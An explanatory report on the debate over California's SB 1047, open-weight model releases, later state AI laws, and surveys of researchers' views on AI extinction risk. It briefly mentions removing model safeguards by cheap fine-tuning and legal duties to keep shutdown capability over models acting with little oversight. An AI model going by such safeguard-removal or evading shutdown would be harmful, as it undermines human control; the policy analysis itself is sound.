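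After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't recall them, see what people do with their copies, or stop them from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on new data). People who fear a catastrophe think this is a good reason for a law, because a released model that turned out to help with building a biological weapon would stay available permanently. But if the law holds developers responsible for what others do with their models, some may decide not to release theirs. Researchers would then lose access to those models even if the law placed no duties on researchers themselves.

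### The licensing debate and the Mozilla statement

In 2023 the main proposal was licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that May that a new agency should license the most capable models, and two senators proposed a licensing system in September. A developer would need the government's permission to build or release such a model, and might then have to meet further conditions, such as monitoring for misuse. OpenAI could monitor a model that ran on its own servers, but no developer can monitor how thousands of strangers use weights they have downloaded. Critics also suspected that large companies wanted rules that only they could afford to follow.

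At the end of October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement conceded that people can abuse open models, but said they can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power. It argued that openness would help independent researchers study AI's risks, regulators monitor large systems, and new developers enter the field.

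The statement gathered 1,821 signatures. Signatories included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, but also Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, known for criticising AI's current harms, and Blake Richards, who had argued that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Some had money at stake, among them the head of the French AI company Mistral and an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so signing did not imply support for releasing every model.

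The argument from scrutiny is strongest for flaws that people can fix. When outsiders find a bug in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix and most users install it. If outsiders find that an open-weight model can help with an attack, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. The statement did not address this difference. Its supporters could reply that outsiders might find the danger in a weaker model before anyone builds a stronger one.

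In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models. Opponents of such rules were therefore well organised before most researchers had heard of SB 1047.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it.

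The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included equally severe harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill's findings mentioned weapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

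Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who reported dangers.

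The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, seeking damages and court orders. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists 12 versions of the bill, and people often argued about different ones. The table compares three stages, using the California Legislature's marked-up text of 5 June for the first and the committee's analysis of 18 June for the second.

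| | Before 5 June | Draft of 18 June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone else the responsible developer | None | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, and over $10 million |
| What the developer must do about the danger | "Reasonably exclude" it | Give "reasonable assurance" against it | Take "reasonable care" to prevent it |
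| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Any in the possession of "a person" | Those the developer controls | The same, in clearer words |
| Outside check | Audits "as appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |

Legislators also removed the bill's only criminal penalty, for lying in a statement to the state, and dropped a proposed regulatory division. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill reflected concerns from the open-source community, citing the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on developers' duties for models outside their control.

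### The "kill switch" and liability for misuse

The best-known academic critic was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern boom in AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (6 August 2024), Li objected that the bill required a "kill switch" in powerful models. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that someone might delete it.

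That would have been a fair reading of the spring text, which required a developer to be able to stop every copy in the possession of "a person", without specifying who. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* records that supporters of open models worried that only closed models could comply. Legislators changed the wording on 5 June, two months before Li's article, and the committee then said that downloaded models would contain no kill switch. A July summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) describes court orders to shut down or delete models, but only models "controlled by developers".

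Li's objection was therefore out of date, as Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, pointed out in an open reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*. One shutdown duty did apply to companies other than the developer. Those that rent out computing power had to be able to cut off customers who used enough of it to train a covered model, but hardly any academics would have used that much.

Li also claimed that the bill would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable, and that "budding coders" could not foresee every use. The bill's $100 million training-cost threshold excluded budding coders, and even large developers would not have been automatically liable for misuse. Under the final version, a developer that took reasonable care would not have broken the law, even if someone used its model in an attack. A court could consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether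 the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

But Li was right that a developer could be liable for something a stranger did. The bill covered harm from modified copies as well as the original, and developers had to test what a model could do after others had changed it. Andrew Ng had made a sharper version of this objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, which attacked the term "hazardous capability". Under the 5 June text, a model could have a hazardous capability even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. Ng read that version correctly. A version from later that month dropped the term but kept the duty to consider modified copies.

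The amendment on expensive fine-tuning did not solve this problem. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters to members of Congress, explained that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. But people can often remove a model's safeguards for far less. Read literally, the final definition of a modified copy excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, but this was probably a drafting mistake, and a cautious company lawyer would not have relied on it.

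Suppose a company is considering giving away a model's weights and sees a 1% chance of having to pay $500 million in damages. Its expected cost is $5 million, before any fines or legal fees. If it sold access instead, it could charge customers enough to cover that cost and watch for misuse. It can do neither if it gives the weights away, so it has more reason to keep them private.

The critics' best argument is therefore their prediction of fewer open releases, which is also the one the bill's text can't settle. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", including models that AI safety researchers needed. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that it would gradually phase out open models near the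 frontier. *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024) made a similar argument after most of the August amendments. Brooks worked for Stability AI, which releases open models, so he had relevant experience and an interest in the outcome.

Wiener answered that the bill would make developers reduce risks before release without unduly burdening people who used open models. The size of its effect would have depended on how courts interpreted "unreasonable risk". Some developers would probably have released less, but "kill" was an exaggeration because developers could still have released any model that did not pose such a risk.

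### Universities and the science of risk

Li warned that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI. But in the same article she acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, and said the law would cover universities only if they received much more money. Even then, many would probably have been exempt, because the bill applied to "persons", which it defined as individuals and nongovernmental organisations. That definition seems to leave out state universities such as the University of California. Li's university, Stanford, is private and would not have had that exemption.

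Academics had more reason to worry in the spring, when the bill covered any model that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, whatever it cost. Training methods improve, so a university might have been able to build such a model cheaply a few years later. The $100 million minimum ensured that a cheap model would not be covered for its performance alone.

The bill also offered academics the prospect of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. It would have set up a group to plan the cluster, but the legislature would still have had to fund it. Li did not mention CalCompute, even though she wanted more public investment in AI.

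The statement from the nine campuses objected to the science behind the bill as well as its effects. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, reported on the statement in CalChamber (2024). Faculty, post-doctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed it, as did post-doctoral researchers and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and considered its "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient.

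They were right that the exemptions might not last. The thresholds exempted the open models that academics were already using, but not necessarily the ones they would want in 2027. Starting that year, a state agency could change the computing threshold, but not remove the $100 million minimum. Whether the benefits were hypothetical depends on what one expects from future models. The committee said the bill covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

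Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a more practical complaint in a 7 August letter from the committee's Democrats. She wrote that nobody yet had standard tests to show whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill would make companies follow official guidance that did not yet exist. The 5 June text had required companies to "implement" all relevant guidance, but the final text only asked them to "consider" it. No amendment could fix the lack of reliable tests, though advocates could reply that companies would develop better ones if the law required them to test.

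Li complained, accurately, that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Wiener had written it to deal with catastrophes, and California was considering separate bills on the other two subjects.

### The supporters and the veto

On 7 August, the day after Li's article, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill "remarkably light-touch" and the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it required no licence or government permission and did not make companies liable for catastrophes that were not their fault. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought the risks probable enough to justify testing.

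They were right about licensing and liability. They also said the bill relied on companies' own risk assessments, but didn't mention that the June draft would also have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The final bill replaced the certificate with an annual audit.

Bengio and colleagues also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company that thinks a disaster will never happen still has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers. It may also fear that a judge will take the risk more seriously than it does.

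The bill's supporters included people in industry as well as professors. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling safety tests for the most powerful models "feasible and appropriate". Hinton also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI opposed the bill.

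The legislature passed the final version of the bill at the end of August. *Open Letter* asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Three Berkeley computer scientists, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, headed the list of signatories, which also included LeCun and Julian Togelius. Only about 20 of the 228 signatories gave a university affiliation, and many of the rest were founders, executives or investors. The list is good evidence that some prominent researchers opposed the bill, but not that most did.

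Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, for reasons that differed from most of the researchers' objections. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it regulated models by size and not by how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Li had also called the threshold arbitrary, but she mainly feared that the bill would restrict too much, while Newsom warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention open models or harm to university research. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

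### Did the bill create opponents?

SB 1047's supporters tried to sound moderate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune (2024) that they focused on "super-reasonable issues" and that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. The bill's text consists mostly of definitions, deadlines and reporting duties. If alarming language were the main cause of hostility to AI safety, the bill should have attracted much less hostility than the op-ed did.

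The critics' own statements suggest a better explanation, that they expected the bill to harm their work. Gonzalez thought he would lose models that he and others needed for research. Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Hugging Face, emphasised that open models make research affordable for universities and small firms, and asked Wiener for changes. Reactance may have added to the critics' resentment, but the practical harms they expected are enough to explain much of the opposition.

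Some of these critics took the risk seriously but disliked the remedy. Li called the bill "well-meaning", said it would fail to deal with "very real issues", and offered to work with Wiener on a better one. Others also rejected the risk itself. One signatory of the veto letter asked Newsom to ignore "doomsayers who have no evidence", and Lofgren complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks. A count of opponents doesn't distinguish these two groups, though a narrower bill could have won over Li more easily than someone who thought there was nothing to regulate.

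Some of the bill's opponents held their views before it was introduced. LeCun and Ng had already signed the Mozilla statement, and both had dismissed extinction risk long before 2024. Companies were also lobbying against the bill, and may have helped spread misunderstandings about it, such as the one about the kill switch. Because the bill was aimed at legislators rather than at persuading researchers, opposition to it is not quite a backlash against outreach. But some of the same organisations worked on both legislation and outreach, and a researcher who thought the Center for AI Safety was trying to take away open models would have had good reason to distrust its next statement.

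Amendments should have reduced the opposition if the bill's content was the problem, but they did so only partly. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, decided after the August amendments that the bill was good on balance. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the legislature with adding flexibility and clarity, but still objected to the bill's basic design. The Berkeley professors asked for a veto even though the final version clearly exempted downloaded models from shutdown. They may have made up their minds by then, but the bill also still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the provision most likely to discourage open releases.

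### Narrower laws in 2025

California and New York then passed laws that provide a rough test of whether less demanding rules draw less opposition. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, nor does it prohibit the release of a risky model.

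New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

Neither law seems to have provoked an academic campaign like the one against SB 1047, and some researchers welcomed California's SB 53. Clark Barrett, who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called it "a positive step" in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. His view may not be typical of researchers, since he works on AI safety and a politician's press release is unlikely to quote critics.

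A third proposal, California's SB 813, would have made safety testing voluntary. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that such modest bills were winning over opponents of the previous year's broader bill, SB 1047. The open letter for SB 813, published by the non-profit Fathom, is weak evidence of this because its first eight signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig, who had all supported SB 1047.

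Li's involvement is better evidence that a critic could help write a safety law. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group on the most powerful models, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53. It is hard to say why SB 53 met less resistance, because its duties were lighter, a leading opponent of the earlier bill had helped shape it, and AI had advanced for another year.

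According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the working group also warned that companies could use their terms of service to threaten independent researchers who found safety flaws. More than 350 researchers and others had asked for legal protection for such work in March 2024, six months before the Berkeley professors asked Newsom for a veto, but SB 53 does not provide that protection.

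## Whether researchers' views on extinction risk have polarized

Surveys show that machine learning researchers disagree a great deal about extinction risk, but not that they have split into two camps or that the warnings of 2023 drove them apart. The open letters for and against SB 1047 give the impression of two camps because people who sign open letters tend to have strong opinions. Most researchers signed none of them, and surveys give a better idea of what those researchers think. Nobody knows whether researchers who disagree have come to dislike each other more, because none of the main surveys measured this.

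### What polarization would look like

Opinions polarize if they spread further apart or cluster at two extremes, with few in between. In affective polarization, two groups come to dislike each other, which can happen without any change in their opinions. A survey that collects only probability estimates would not detect it.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. To calculate it, take each answer's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares, and take the square root. A rough test for two peaks is the bimodality coefficient:

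(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are, and kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few answers far from the average. The bimodality coefficient combines the two. A bell curve scores 1/3, answers spread evenly along the scale score 5/9 (about 0.56), and two tight clusters score close to the maximum of 1. A score above 5/9 is a hint that the answers may have two peaks.

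In both of these invented samples of ten researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%.

| Ten estimates (%) | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 5 | 21 | 23.7 | 0.98 |

The two groups have the same median, so a headline that gave only the median would not show how they differ. Members of the first group nearly agree, while the second includes four people who dismiss the danger and four who think extinction is as likely as not.

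The coefficient can also mislead. If the last person in the first sample answers 50% instead of 8%, the score jumps from 0.40 to 0.99, even though only one person disagrees with the other nine. Answers about extinction tend to be lopsided in this way, with many low estimates and a few very high ones. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of polarization unless one also checked how many people were in the middle.

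### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has published three rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which is sent to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In one question, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

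*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared 738 survey respondents from the summer of 2022 with 2,778 from October 2023. The 2016 mean and the share answering 0% are from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the shares answering 50% or more are from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). A dash means none of these sources gives the figure.

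| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share answering 0% | – | 25% | – |
| Share answering 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 3% | 9% | – |

Researchers' opinions probably spread out between 2016 and 2022. The median stayed the same, but the share of researchers who gave disaster at least a 50% chance tripled, which pulled up the mean. The change came before ChatGPT and the pause letter. Earlier outreach and progress in AI may each have contributed. The growth was among the most worried researchers, so it is not evidence of a backlash.

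Even in 2022, about two-thirds of respondents gave answers between 0% and 50%, rather than splitting into two camps at the extremes. Subtracting the published shares gives 25% who answered 0%, about 27% between 0% and 10%, about 39% from 10% up to 50%, and 9% at 50% or more.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the mean estimate fell back to 9%, and fewer people answered 10% or more. The TIME op-ed and both open letters appeared during that time. If they had polarized researchers, the highest estimates should have become more common, or the mean should have moved further from the median.

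A backfire effect could also explain a fall in concern after a year of loud warnings, but the median didn't move and support for safety research held steady. The share of respondents who thought society should give such research more priority was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Researchers who had reacted against the warnings would probably have become less supportive of safety research as well.

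A change in who answered may also explain part of the fall. The comparison includes answers from only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022, but from 2,704 of the 2,778 in 2023. In the extreme case where all 179 missing people would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share answering 10% or more would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023. This probably matters less, because authors from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample.

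### Measuring the spread

Grace and colleagues do not report a standard deviation or a bimodality coefficient for these probabilities. Anyone could calculate both from the anonymised answers, which are public. Tom Adamczewski has also released code for analysing the 2023 data, announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

The published percentages are enough to estimate results for two related questions. In one, respondents rated how much priority society should give AI safety research, from "much less" to "much more". In the other, they read Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and rated how important a problem this was, from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". Scoring the five answers from 1 to 5 gives these approximate results.

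| Question | Year | Standard deviation | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for safety research | 2016 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Priority for safety research | 2022 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Priority for safety research | 2023 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Importance of Russell's problem | 2022 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| Importance of Russell's problem | 2023 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

All five coefficients are below 5/9, and both measures fell slightly on both questions between 2022 and 2023. The coefficient for safety research rose after 2016 because answers became more concentrated at the favourable end, not because the field split. The share choosing "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while the share choosing "much less" fell from 5% to 2%.

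Researchers' views on Russell's problem became less polarized. The share who called it unreal or unimportant fell from 18% to 14%, and the share who put it among the field's most important problems fell from 21% to 13%, so a larger share gave answers in between.

Researchers were more evenly divided about how fast AI should advance. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. Fairly few chose the extremes, with 5% wanting much slower progress and 16% much faster. If the field does split, it may well split over policy before it splits over how likely extinction is. But AI Impacts had not asked this question in 2022, so there is no trend to report.

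### How much the wording matters

Each participant in the 2023 survey also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the mean and median answers to each.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
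| The same, because people fail to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The gap between the median and the mean in the first row shows how widely respondents disagreed. Half answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. The phrase "researchers put the risk at 5%" leaves out these higher estimates.

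The answers are also hard to reconcile. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may account for some of this. It is harder to explain why the same pool of researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of only 9% when the question gave extinction as the example. Some may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, but the wording probably made a difference too. The gap of about seven points between the two means is larger than the change from 2022 to 2023.

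Many respondents therefore seem not to have had a settled estimate in mind. This makes it less likely that researchers have split into entrenched camps, because people who have taken sides usually know their side's position.

The views of optimists and pessimists also overlapped. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

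An agree-or-disagree question can make researchers with similar views look polarized. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, of whom 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. Two researchers who put the chance at 4% and 6% might well give opposite answers.

### What worries researchers most

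The University College London (UCL) survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. Its question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In their March 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues report that existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control 4.0%, and hype 5.1%. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the focus of AI safety.

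A researcher's top worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with false information might reasonably name misinformation as their top worry. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at zero might give the same answer, and the UCL survey would count the two as the same.

ESPAI respondents had similar priorities. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of 11 scenarios by the number of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. Researchers can worry mostly about harms they expect soon and still give extinction a probability that would alarm the public.

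The 3% also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 free-text answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes sorting most of them by hand and says the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Few respondents who mentioned misuse gave a specific example, so some may have been thinking of engineered viruses and others of students cheating. Still, the categories for existential risk, alignment, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears add up to only 12%, and may count some answers more than once, so extinction was clearly not most researchers' main worry.

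The answers also seem too varied to come from two camps. They fell into about 50 categories, none with more than 11% of the total. Worries about extinction and worries about hype were the closest to opposing sides, but together they made up less than a tenth of the answers. Respondents divided more sharply over whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, with 51% agreeing, 24% disagreeing and 25% doing neither. But even those who thought it was inevitable rarely named extinction or alignment as their main worry.

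These findings come from a single survey in June and July 2024, so they can't show whether opinions were moving apart. The survey's 7.6% response rate includes everyone who began the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were only about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

### Seeing high risk and high benefit together

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard tested more directly whether researchers divide into enthusiasts and critics. They surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI and grouped them by their pattern of answers about its risks and benefits. The results appeared in 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues summarise them and compare them with a survey of the public.

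| Attitude profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Only 30% of scientists were either positive or sceptical, so the field did not consist of two camps. The largest group expected AI to do a lot of good and a lot of harm, so campaigners would have learned little by asking them whether they were for or against AI.

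The survey is limited as evidence of views on extinction risk because it concerned AI's effects on society generally. According to *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao 2022), a doctoral dissertation based on the same data, the survey took place in March and April 2022. That was before ChatGPT and the open letters, so the survey cannot show their effect. All the participants worked in the United States. Fewer than half were in computer and information science, and 19% were in medical sciences. People who apply AI to medicine may have less at stake in a dispute over extinction risk than people who build large models.

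### Surveys as a form of outreach

Asking thousands of researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction also brings the subject to their attention, and the survey's results make headlines. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace gives as a reason for the survey that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the public ought to know if that was false. This reason is close to the aims of outreach.

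Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, told Scientific American that people were using vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" to hide more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. If he is right, that weakens the answers as forecasts much more than as evidence of whether researchers disagree.

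Grace replies that concerned researchers did not skew the results much. In the invitation, AI Impacts described the survey as being about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered participants $50 each to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions probably did not drive many people away.

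Her best evidence is that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among people who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought. People with a passion for AI safety can't have produced that figure.

These are good reasons to trust the median, but polarization depends on the extreme estimates. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of such machines. If people with this interest were especially keen to take part, they could have inflated the number of very high estimates without moving the median.

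Researchers hostile to AI risk outreach could be underrepresented in surveys because they decline to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined its survey explain why. Of the 12 who did, two feared that the results would help campaigns to slow AI down, or would draw attention away from more systemic problems. Grace doubts that such people make up as much as 10% of those who don't respond. She may be right, but 12 replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to confirm it.

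Suppose that in 2022, researchers who would have answered 0% were half as likely to take part as everyone else. The true share of zeros would then have been 40% rather than the observed 25%, and the share answering 10% or more would have been 38% rather than 48%. On the five-point questions, missing dismissive researchers would make the field look more united than it was. The effect on the spread of probabilities is harder to predict, because 0% is only five percentage points from the median and extra zeros could lower the standard deviation.

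Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, pointed out that the AI Impacts survey also left out the leading AI ethics conferences, where opposition to extinction talk is probably strongest. She ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask for more work, and she suspected that busy senior people were under-represented. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But those who did take part gave similar answers, with 59% putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

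O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as experts who can foresee the future, and leaves little room for other ideas of risk. Grace criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The UCL team offered no payment and reported no comparison with people who didn't reply, so hostile or indifferent researchers may well be missing from its results too. Neither survey found two camps, so the dispute over method matters less here than it would for estimating how many researchers are worried.

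### What nobody has measured

The latest comparable published answers are from October 2023, before SB 1047, before industry donors put large sums into fighting AI regulation, and before Jacob Coxon's resignation. Researchers' views could have diverged widely since then. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results would be out soon, but they do not seem to have been published. The clusters Field found in 2025 don't show whether researchers have polarized, since they group statements rather than people.

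No published survey seems to have followed the same researchers through the warnings of 2023. Suppose that half the field put the risk at 2% before the pause letter and the other half at 8%, and that a year later the two halves had swapped. The median, mean and standard deviation would be unchanged, although every researcher had changed their mind. The field also changes each year as new people publish at its conferences and others leave. Repeated answers from the same people would show whether those who were sceptical before an open letter became more so afterwards. In 2022, before the open letters, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019 so that it could compare their answers over time, but its account of the 2022 survey includes no results from this group.

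Dislike between the camps would be easy to measure. Political scientists often ask people to rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If sceptics' average rating of AI safety researchers fell from 60 to 40 while their estimate of extinction risk stayed at 1%, that would be affective polarization, but ESPAI would show no change.

The ESPAI question that comes closest to measuring contempt, first asked in 2016, is how far people's concerns come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and in 2023, 55% did. These answers give no sign that contempt grew in 2023, the year of the open letters. But researchers can think worried people are mistaken without disliking them, and the question was about people in general, not the colleagues who signed the letters.

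## Whether unwelcome persuasion backfires: the psychological evidence

The main surveys of ML researchers don't show how a warning affects the people who hear it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this in experiments on other people, mostly using messages about health or party politics. Those experiments suggest that people often resent unwelcome messages but rarely end up believing the opposite. But resentment can make them like and trust the messenger less.

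### Reactance

Jack Brehm, an American psychologist, proposed reactance theory in 1966. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that people see themselves as free to act, feel and think in certain ways, and try to win back any freedom that someone threatens. They react more strongly when the freedom is more important to them. On this theory, a researcher would resent a demand to change careers much more than a request to read a paper.

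People can restore a freedom directly by doing the opposite of what a message asks, as when a student reads a warning about alcohol and goes out drinking. They can also restore it indirectly, by deciding that the problem isn't real or by disparaging whoever raised it. A researcher could therefore react strongly to a warning about extinction without changing their estimate of how likely extinction is.

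Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers tended to blame it for any message that failed. In 2005, Dillard and Shen tested a way to measure it in two experiments, using messages that urged people to floss in one and students to drink less in the other. Participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message had made them, and wrote down what they were thinking as they read it. Anger and negative thoughts were so closely linked that the data fitted best when Dillard and Shen treated them as a single reaction. That reaction accounted for the whole effect of threatening wording on attitudes and intentions.

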